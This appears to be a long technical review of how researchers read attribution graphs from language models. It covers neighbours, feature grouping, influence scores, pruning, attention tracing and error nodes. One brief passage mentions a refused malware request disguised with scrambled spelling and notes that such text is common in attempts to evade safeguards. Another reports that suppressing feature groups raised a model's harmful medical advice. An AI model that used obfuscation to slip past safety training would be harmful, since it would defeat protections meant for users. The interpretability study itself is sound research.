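Yoghourdjian and colleagues tested only finding shortest paths. They argue that this task represents many others because it includes telling lines apart, inspecting neighbours and remembering which nodes have already been checked. The argument is reasonable for other tasks that involve following paths, but it does not extend to spotting a cluster, which may need none of those steps.

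An experiment with one task can show how performance on it changes with graph size, and even that people seem to change their method, but not whether another task would fail at the same size. People might still find clusters in a graph of 100 nodes where they can no longer find paths. The experiment also cannot show that the brain activity is specific to finding paths, since a hard question about common neighbours might produce the same pattern just because it is hard.

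To compare tasks, experimenters need the same people to do several of them under the same conditions. Zhang, Gröne and colleagues (2025) used this design in virtual reality in *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation*. Each participant found the length of a shortest path, counted the common neighbours of two nodes and memorized a path. Participants did each task with few and many apparent crossings, narrow and wide crossing angles, and small and large depth gaps between the crossing links.

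This design lets an experimenter check whether crossings reduce performance more on one task than on another. Zhang and colleagues counted only crossings on the links that mattered for each task, such as those on the shortest path. This makes the tasks easier to compare, but if the 2020 results are right, it leaves out much of what makes paths hard to find in a crowded graph. The tasks would also need to involve similar numbers of links. Otherwise, crossings might reduce performance more on the path task just because it has more lines to trace.

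## Direct inputs and groups of features: the Michael Jordan graph

A researcher who opens an attribution graph usually wants to know what raised or lowered the score of the model's answer. Finding this out is an adjacency task on the output node. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how much a reader can learn from this task. Their 18-layer research model completes the prompt with "basketball", which it gives a probability of 65 percent.

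### Two routes to "basketball"

The simplified diagram has two main routes. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport", which activate features for sports in general and features labelled "say a sport". These raise the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, which activate features related to basketball. The basketball features have positive links to the "basketball" output and negative links to the "football" output.

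The signs matter because both routes reach both outputs, so a reader who ignored them would count the basketball features as support for "football". Suppose the "say a sport" features add 2 to the score of each sport, and the basketball features add 3 to "basketball" and subtract 1 from "football". Then "basketball" scores 5 and "football" scores 1. In a language model, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is $e$ (about 2.72) raised to the difference between their scores, so "basketball" is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as "football". Without the negative link, the difference would be 3 and the ratio about 20.

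The Michael Jordan features also link directly to the "basketball" output. These links represent information that attention carries to the end of the prompt without passing through another feature. The direct inputs to "basketball" therefore include both the Michael Jordan features and the basketball features, but the list doesn't show that one group feeds the other. To find that out, the reader must also list the inputs to the basketball features, which is the first step of an accessibility task.

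### Reading one node at a time

Working back from "basketball" takes several small steps, most of which have a place in the 2006 taxonomy.

| Step | Task in the 2006 taxonomy |
|---|---|
| List the inputs of "basketball" | Adjacency, with a filter for incoming links |
| Find the strongest inputs | Sort links by weight |
| Separate inputs that raise the score from those that lower it | Filter links by sign |
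| Read example texts for one input | Retrieve the attributes of a node |
| Go back to an input seen earlier | Return to a node while browsing |

The viewer's sorted list of a node's neighbours covers the first two steps. Ameisen and colleagues designed the interface so that readers could follow important paths, return to nodes they had already explored, and see a feature's details only when needed. Readers can also hold down a key and click a node to add it to a smaller graph, which stays available while they look elsewhere. Accessibility tasks are hard because of how much readers have to remember, and the smaller graph reduces that load.

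Neuronpedia's public version shows a short description when the reader points at a feature (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Readers can also save the nodes they select and share them through a link, so that others can check a path they found.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the interface to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and they warn readers that the interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn.

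### Testing the two routes

To test the diagram, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the output but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two routes run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features, which are in the middle of the second route, also had a large effect on the output.

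These results are stronger evidence for the routes than for any single link. The experiments hold attention fixed, as the graph does, so the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph. For example, suppressing the Michael Jordan features is nearly guaranteed to weaken the basketball features. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the real test is whether the later effects also match, including the change in the output.

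The tests are also coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group at once, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity because setting them to zero changes too little. Researchers could test the negative links specifically by suppressing the basketball features and checking whether the score of "football" rises.

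### Naming the features

A list of neighbours is of little use until the reader knows what they respond to. Ameisen and colleagues named features by hand, sometimes starting from a label written by a language model, though they generally found human labels more reliable. The easiest features to name are in the early layers, where many respond to a particular word, and in the late layers, where many promote a particular next word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. The researchers named those by looking at example texts, the words each feature directly promotes or suppresses, and the features it is linked to.

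Using links as evidence for a feature's name can make an argument circular. If a researcher calls a feature "basketball" partly because it feeds the "basketball" output, the link between the two is not a new finding. Example texts give more independent evidence, but they can also mislead. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check features against every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found they had made many mistakes when relying on example texts alone. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

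Automatic labelling has become better at avoiding one common mistake. Lin describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers", although the word right after the feature's strongest response in the example texts was always "8". A newer method, which shows these following words to the language model separately, labelled the feature "say 8". Lin cautions that the newer method favours short labels and may miss patterns that run across longer texts.

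### Grouping features into supernodes

Even when features are well named, many seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to be narrower in larger transcoders. The neighbours of one such feature therefore explain only part of why the model says "during".

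Researchers deal with this by grouping features into supernodes, the boxes in the simplified diagrams. The Michael Jordan supernode contains features sensitive to "Michael", a first-layer feature that already recognizes the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. One responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share something that matters on the prompt. A supernode's name therefore describes what its features do on this prompt, and may be a poor guide to what they do on others.

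The criteria for grouping features depend on the claim researchers want to make. Researchers may group features that respond in similar contexts, have similar connections to input or output words, or have similar inputs and outputs in the graph. In general, they want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

This task differs from finding clusters in the 2006 sense, which depends on links alone. Two features in the same layer cannot be linked, but a reader may well group them if both respond to Michael Jordan. The Michael Jordan features feed the basketball features, so a program that grouped nodes by their links might put them all in one box and hide the step that the reader wants to show. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, including clustering based on the graph's adjacency matrix, and found that no method could produce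 all the groupings they needed.

Grouping also changes what an arrow means. In the metagraphs of Saket and colleagues, two groups are joined if any member of one is joined to any member of the other. Ameisen and colleagues instead add up the links from the source group to each feature in the target group, then average these totals, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own group.

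Suppose the target group has two features, with totals of 6 and 2. If the first gets all its input from outside the group and the second gets half, the arrow's strength is

$$\frac{1 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2}{1 + 0.5} \approx 4.7$$

If two features with equal weight had totals of 6 and −6, the average would be zero, and the diagram would show no connection despite two strong links. This is a good reason to keep features with opposite effects in separate groups.

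Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. In their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This stopped them from adjusting a group to fit the results, but it doesn't show that other researchers would have formed the same groups.

### Neighbours that the graph leaves out

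An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it can omit a feature whose inactivity explains the output. An inactive feature contributes nothing to any other node, but it may be inactive because another feature suppressed it.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its input is above 1. A question about a person adds 3, which is enough to activate the feature if the name is unfamiliar. If the name is familiar, another feature subtracts 5, which brings the input to −2 and keeps the "can't answer" feature inactive.

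The graph for the familiar name omits both the "can't answer" feature and the link of −5 that turned it off. A reader who did the adjacency task perfectly, listing every output shown for the familiar-name feature, would still miss what may be that feature's most important effect.

The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They looked for features active on at least one prompt in each pair. Finding a missing neighbour therefore required comparing graphs.

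Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but it is hard to know which of tens of millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues suggest another way to search, by switching off active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones become active. This would not require a second prompt, but it would miss a feature that two others were each strong enough to suppress alone.

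### The cost of reading by hand

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use a recorded discussion among researchers to estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate one to two hours in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Neither estimate comes from a timed experiment.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At two hours per prompt, each success would take about eight hours, or less if researchers give up early on unpromising graphs. The published examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

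The estimates do not separate the time spent finding neighbours from the time spent naming and grouping them. Naming probably takes longer, since the viewer shows neighbours in one click. Birardi and Paulo kept 1,182 features in the graph of one short prompt about a state capital. Reading the example texts for all of them, at a minute each, would take almost 20 hours. A person who finishes in two hours must skip most of the features, so the order in which the viewer lists them may strongly affect what the person finds.

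In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) asked 33 people to judge circuits from image models rather than language models. Each circuit shows connected neurons from successive layers, with pictures that strongly activate each neuron. For example, a circuit for a photograph of a scoreboard might represent the sky behind it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the circuits 3.65 on average for relevance to the image, 4.0 for how well they covered its different concepts, and 4.45 for how well they represented what several images had in common. More than 90 percent found the connections appropriate, and 70 percent thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those from an earlier method.

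Kwon and colleagues report opinions about finished circuits but no reading times or scores on questions with correct answers, so their results can't show which tasks people find hard. Someone can agree that a connection between two blue patterns looks sensible without being able to find it in a larger graph or notice that a stronger one is missing. The experiments on ordinary graphs timed readers on separate tasks, but none of the studies in these papers did.

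### Grouping features with probe prompts

Several teams have tried to automate the slow parts of the work. Birardi and Paulo use a method they call probe prompting, which tests each feature on four or five extra prompts that a language model writes to resemble the original but with different content. On the original prompt about a state capital, one feature responded most strongly to the word "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the extra prompts it responded to "is", "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital", so their program labelled it "say capital".

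Fixed rules sort features into four roles. A feature may respond to one content word, to several related words, to a whole phrase, or to small words that come just before the word it promotes. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see why a feature is in a group and move it if necessary.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In each, they suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model switched answers. The table shows how often it did. One control used random features matched for number and layer, and the other used the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of their names.

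| Type of question | Pairs tested | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain something the controls lack, though the results for painters are poor. Birardi and Paulo searched for the strength and combination of groups that worked best for each pair, so the figures show what is possible after tuning. They ran a similar search over strengths for the random features.

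They could compare their groups with human ones on only one graph, whose answer is "Austin". When they tried to switch each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin, they succeeded 40 times with their own groups, 38 times with the human groups, and never with random features. The difference of two is too small to favour either method, and the features to suppress came from the program in both cases.

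The human version of that graph had 21 features in five groups, while the program sorted 458 features into eight. The larger set accounts for more of the influence in the graph, but the human set did almost as well on the switching test and is much easier to read.

The random features also showed a weakness in a common type of test. In three of the four types of question, they weakened the original answer more than the named groups did, even though they rarely produced the intended new one. A drop in the score of "basketball" after researchers suppress some features is therefore weak evidence that they named those features correctly. The Michael Jordan experiment provides better evidence, because each route responded much less when researchers suppressed the other.

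### Grouping by inputs and outputs

*ADAG* groups neurons without using example texts. For each neuron, Arora and colleagues compute how much its activity depends on each input token and how much it raises or lowers each likely output. They count both direct and indirect effects, so this is closer to a weighted accessibility task than to listing neighbours.

Two neurons are similar only if they match on both sides. If $a$ is the similarity of their inputs and $c$ the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity on a prompt is

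$$\frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.1, the combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons both respond to "Jordan" but have opposite effects on the outputs, their combined similarity is zero. With 64 groups, almost none of the pairs that *ADAG* grouped together had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10 to 23 percent for three standard clustering methods. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

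A language model then describes each group, and another model predicts the group's measured effects from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had already formed. For inputs, the average scores were 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, they were 0.81 and 0.65. But the language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description.

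A group's description can score well and still mislead. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user asks about leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its replies. Switching off a group named "pills safety redirect" raised the figure to 88 percent, as the name would suggest. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56 percent, both the opposite of what a reader would expect from the names.

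This may be because the descriptions concern each group's effect on the first token of the reply, while the test assessed the whole reply. A group might make a cautious opening more likely without making the advice that follows any safer.

### Grouping by description alone

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. The language model GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature from example texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, groups them and names the groups. Next, it goes through the remaining features in batches. Finally, it merges groups that mean the same thing and drops those that seem irrelevant. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

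They compared the results with human-made groups on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B, using two tests. In one, a language model was given the description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of that group. In the other, it was given ten texts and had to pick the five that activated features in the group.

| Groups | Correct features | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
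| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The program and the human annotators did about equally well on the test with texts, which is the fairer comparison. The other test favours the program, because the program formed its groups by reading the same type of description that the test uses. A person may group two features because they play the same role on a prompt, even if their descriptions are quite different.

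The program also found the expected intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. These questions are easy in one respect, because the step is a state or country whose name readily appears in a description. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about.

The program takes little compute, so researchers can run it on many passages to search for graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, used another language model to rate the results, and looked at ten of them by hand. They found two interesting. In one, the passage described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. This suggests the model was already preparing to name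 a river.

The program ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the links between features. It also doesn't work backwards from the output the way people often do. It can show that river features were active before the model wrote "Fork", but a reader has to follow the links to find out whether those features contributed to that word and which part of the passage activated them.

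## Which input tokens reach an output: the acronym graph

An output's direct inputs may not include the prompt words it came from. To find those words, a reader has to trace the output back to the prompt, which is a backward accessibility task. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with an invented organization, where their 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" at 99 percent probability.

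### Three routes to "DAG"

The simplified diagram has three main routes, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place. "Digital" leads to "say D_", "Analytics" to "say _A" and "Group" to "say _G", where an underscore stands for any letter. The first two routes join at "say DA_", and all three lead to "say DAG" and the output. Each word's features also link directly to the output.

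Two other groups of features raise the score. One responds to being inside an acronym, and the other to an N at the start of an acronym. They help explain why the model writes an acronym and continues from the N already in the prompt.

To test the routes, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a group to the negative of its normal activation and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing "Group" weakened "say _G", and suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for that word's first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected from the diagram.

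The result for "say DA_" is weaker evidence than it seems. One of its features gets its strongest input directly from a "Digital" feature rather than through "say D_". As in the Michael Jordan experiments, a direct effect is almost certain to match the graph, so at least part of the drop was almost guaranteed.

Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, but this is not strong evidence against the "Analytics" route, because "say _A" contains one feature while "say D_" contains six. The output did respond when the researchers set that one feature to minus five times its normal activation. The effect of an intervention therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers put in the group.

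Other models also have features for letters. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues describe features for properties such as "begins with the letter A". These features are most common where spelling or sound matters.

### Why reachability says little

The simplified diagram shows clearly which tokens reach the output, but only because people and a program had already removed most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the full version to a very large, fully connected neural network. Almost every feature has some link, however weak, to every later feature it could affect. A backward search from "DAG" in the full graph would therefore find "The" and "National" as well as the three words that supply the letters.

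The small example graph from the 2006 tasks has the same problem, even though it has only nine links. A backward search from *y* finds all three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show which token mattered most.

A token may reach the output through many weak paths that add up to a strong effect, so readers who ignore weak links can miss it. Suppose a token feeds ten features, each of those feeds ten in the next layer, and so on through four layers of ten. There are then 10,000 paths from the token to the output, which is too many to add up by eye, so a program has to do it.

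### Adding up the paths

Ameisen and colleagues use a measure called influence. They start with the adjacency matrix, whose rows are targets, and replace each link weight with its absolute value. They then divide each node's incoming weights by their total, so that the weights add to 1. For example, incoming weights of 6, 1 and −3 become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The resulting matrix is $A$.

The strength of a path is the product of the scaled links along it. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-link paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-link paths, and so on. The influence of one node on another is the sum over paths of every length:

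$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum has a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops, so every path ends. A program can use the formula on the right to compute the total without listing any paths.

Now give the example graph these scaled weights:

| Target | Scaled incoming links |
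|---|---|
| *p* | 0.9 from *a*, 0.1 from *b* |
| *q* | 1 from *b* |
| *r* | 1 from *c* |
| *s* | 0.7 from *p*, 0.3 from *q* |
| *y* | 0.6 from *s*, 0.1 from *q*, 0.3 from *r* |

Five paths lead from a token to *y*:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| *a* → *p* → *s* → *y* | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 |
| *b* → *q* → *s* → *y* | 1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.180 |
| *b* → *q* → *y* | 1 × 0.1 = 0.100 |
| *b* → *p* → *s* → *y* | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 |
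| *c* → *r* → *y* | 1 × 0.3 = 0.300 |

The influence on *y* is 0.378 from *a*, 0.322 from *b* and 0.300 from *c*. These add to 1 because all influence on *y* originates from a token.

A reader who compares only the strongest path from each token will wrongly rank *c* (0.30) above *b* (0.18). Working backwards through a sorted list of inputs leads to the same mistake. The strongest input of *y* is *s*, which leads back through *p* to *a*. The next strongest is *r*, which leads to *c*. *b* reaches *y* mostly through *q*, which is last in the list, so a reader who stops early may miss it.

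In the 2006 taxonomy's terms, ranking tokens by influence combines an accessibility task with computing a derived value and sorting. The accessibility task is trivial here because every token reaches the output. The experiments on accessibility asked people to count the nodes within a few links, so they provide little evidence of how well people can judge influence.

### What absolute values hide

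Influence doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the output's score. Suppose the links into *y* were 6 from *s*, 1 from *q* and −3 from *r* before scaling, giving *y* a score of 4. Without *c*, *r* would be inactive and the score would be 7. So *c* lowers the score, yet its influence of 0.300 is almost as high as that of *b*, which raises it.

In the acronym graph, one "say DA_" feature gets inputs of mixed sign from three "Group" features (0.007, −0.005 and −0.011). The inputs sum to −0.009, so together the three features directly weaken "say DA_" slightly. Their absolute values sum to 0.023.

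Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative links to zero before scaling. In the example, this raises the influence of *a* to 0.54 and *b* to 0.46, and sets that of *c* to 0. A reader would then wrongly conclude that *c* made no difference.

Keeping the signs creates another problem, because positive and negative paths of equal strength cancel. A program that prunes nodes by their signed totals could remove a node with two strong effects. It is probably better to use absolute values to decide what to show, then check the signs along the main paths.

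Influence also combines several outputs, weighting each by its probability. This matters little for "DAG", which has nearly all the probability. When two outputs have similar probabilities, a token that raises both equally can have a lot of influence without affecting which is more likely. For such cases, the library that Hanna and colleagues describe can instead trace the difference between the two outputs' scores.

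### Pruning by influence

The viewer shows only the most influential part of the graph. The program ranks nodes by their influence on the outputs and keeps them from the top down until they account for a set share of the total influence, by default about 80 percent. It then filters links in a similar way, scoring each by its scaled weight times the influence of the node it feeds, and by default keeps links with about 98 percent of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues say these thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand.

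There are four published versions of the graph for another acronym prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from nodes in the graph, giving more weight to influential nodes. Input from error nodes and pruned nodes counts as missing.

| Threshold for nodes | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

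Going from 0.95 to 0.8 removes about three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. This is a good tradeoff for finding the main routes, but a worse one for showing that a token played no part, since the evidence may be among the 181 missing nodes.

The small graph shows how pruning can mislead. The influence of each node on *y* is as follows.

| Node | Influence on *y* | Running share of total |
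|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.600 | 23% |
| *p* | 0.420 | 39% |
| *a* | 0.378 | 54% |
| *b* | 0.322 | 66% |
| *c* | 0.300 | 78% |
| *r* | 0.300 | 89% |
| *q* | 0.280 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the program keeps *s*, *p*, *a* and *b* along with the output *y*. The token *c* no longer reaches *y*, although it has 30 percent of the tokens' influence. The token *b* still reaches *y*, but only through *p*, the weakest of its three paths. In the pruned graph, *a* appears to matter nine times as much as *b* (0.378 against 0.042), although the two are nearly equal.

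This happens because the program ranks nodes one at a time, and the paths from *b* go mostly through *q*, which has slightly less influence than the others. The problem should be milder in a large graph, where a token usually has many routes. Even so, it is safer to calculate the influence of tokens before pruning and to use the pruned graph only to trace the main routes.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the features to be active less often. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and found that combining it with pruning works best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

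### Does influence predict what interventions do?

Influence is calculated on the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it against the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence, which also counts indirect paths, predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct link to the output did, and the direct link predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

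They also measured how switching off one feature affects later features. The rank correlation between these effects and influence was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Influence therefore helps predict which effects will be large, but it ranks many pairs of effects in the wrong order.

One reason may be that features have thresholds, so removing even a minor source can turn a feature off. Other features may also become active and make up for the loss.

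The 0.72 figure doesn't show how well the graph predicts the direction of an effect, because Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with each effect's absolute size. They also held attention fixed in their interventions, so neither the influence scores nor the measured effects include anything that works by changing attention.

Longer traces are less reliable than short ones. In another test, the researchers made the same change to the corrected copy and to the original model. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A path from an early layer to a late one may have few links, but the change still has to pass through all the layers between them.

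### When a token works through attention

The word "National" has very little influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which their graph cannot show. A low influence score therefore means only that a token contributed little given where the model attended.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a simpler prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", with "Sally". The graph has strong links from features on the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" output. Tracing the output back correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" mattered, but not why the model copied that word instead of another.

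Researchers already knew a likely answer from earlier work on smaller models. Each attention layer contains several units called heads, which carry information from one position to another. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it last time. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give an explanation that older methods could, and that fixed attention makes some of their graphs essentially useless.

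Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to put this information back. To decide where to attend, a head gives each available position a score, which depends on both the position doing the reading and the position it might read from. If features describe both positions, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, a_j \, m_{ij}$$

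where $a_i$ is the activation of a feature at the reading position, $a_j$ is the activation of a feature at the other position, and $m_{ij}$ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. The full formula also has terms for errors and for the head's fixed preferences. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head, so the researchers sort them by size and look at the top of the list.

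They also calculate how much each head contributes to each link. This is hard in the usual graph because a link can skip many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers skipped. They therefore use features for the model's state at every layer and link only neighbouring layers. But this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so the link weights may hold only for very small changes.

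In the "Aunt Sally" graph, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the end of the prompt. These heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Before this, other heads pass information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". The first "Aunt" therefore contributes to the answer by making "Sally" easier for a later head to find.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to decide where to attend. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. This required changing between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests other heads had been compensating.

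### The same token, a different answer

Another example shows that tracing an output back to a token can explain little about the output. When asked to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to whether a banana is yellow and "No" to whether it is red. In both graphs, tracing back from the answer leads to features on "banana", but the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ.

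The difference is in which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. A list of the tokens that reach the answer would be much the same in both cases. In the yellow version, Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input these heads use to choose where to attend, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

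This kind of explanation does not fit easily into an ordinary graph, because a link joins two nodes and here the effect of "banana" on the answer depends on a third, the colour. The task taxonomies are based on links between pairs, so none of them includes a task for finding what made a link possible. To find this, a reader has to choose a link, find the heads that carried it, look up the pairs of features behind their scores, and trace both members of a pair back to the prompt.

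The pairs also only partly explain why a head attends to a position. Positions compete for a fixed total of attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because other positions have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can calculate every position's score, but they have no automatic way to find which low scores mattered.

### Later work on attention

To make attention simpler, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens. The retrained model used 0.22 percent of the possible connections and predicted text almost as well as before. To account for 90 percent of an average link in its attribution graphs, the researchers needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. Finding the heads behind the links of one graph took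 minutes instead of hours.

The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, which may have learned a different way to do the task, so they can't establish how the original model did it. This approach is most useful to someone who can choose which model to run.

Neuronpedia's attention nodes also help to explain where a model attends. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced them for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. When a reader selects one of these nodes, the side panel lists the features, and pairs of features, that contributed most to its attending from one position to another. The reader can then look in one place for both a node's inputs and the reasons it attends to a token.

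Researchers still use graphs with fixed attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them and saves memory by tracing the inputs of only the 7,500 most influential features.

Knowing where a head attends may not be enough to identify the word that mattered. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues describe a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A reader would have to trace back another step from the "a" to find the source of the information. The researchers say they still only partially understand this head.

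### Where error nodes end the trace

A backward trace can also stop at an error node before it reaches a token, because error nodes have no inputs. The third-strongest input to the "say DA_" feature described earlier is an error node at the final "N", in layer 12. By that layer, attention could have moved information there from any earlier word, so a reader can't tell from the node's position which word was responsible.

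Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with a replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to the tokens. If half the input of *r* in the small graph came from an error node instead of *c*, the influence of *c* would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, and the replacement score would be 0.85.

Errors compound along a path. If every node got 20 percent of its input from error nodes, 64 percent of the influence would remain after two links, but only 41 percent after four. This may be why cross-layer features, which give shorter paths, have higher replacement scores than per-layer features. On one prompt, the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, although the completeness scores were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78).

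On some prompts, hardly any of the input can be traced to the output. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, such as "pASWORdS", which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features. They note that the features were likely to do badly on text so unlike their training data. The problem may be common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often use unusual text.

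Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important routes in many other graphs. Adding attention does not remove them. Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph showed only that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list of options. After adding attention, they found that the model selected the option marked by "correct answer" features, and they could change its answer by moving those features to another option. But when they tried to trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from the other tokens.

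## What several inputs or prompts share: the addition and antonym graphs

To add two numbers, a model has to combine them somewhere. To find where, a reader has to look for features that take input from both numbers, because tracing the answer back to the prompt shows only that both matter. This search is a common-connection task. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95".

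### The routes to 95

Some features on each number respond to its last digit, some to the exact number and some to its rough size. In the simplified diagram, these lead to three main routes. One works out the last digit of the sum, and the other two work out its size at different levels of precision. Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit route and the least precise route in more detail.

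| Step | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for one number | Add a number ending in 9 | Add a number near 57 |
| Feature for both numbers | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 |
| Feature for the sum | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 |

The size route's estimate of 92 is slightly off, but the closest number ending in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

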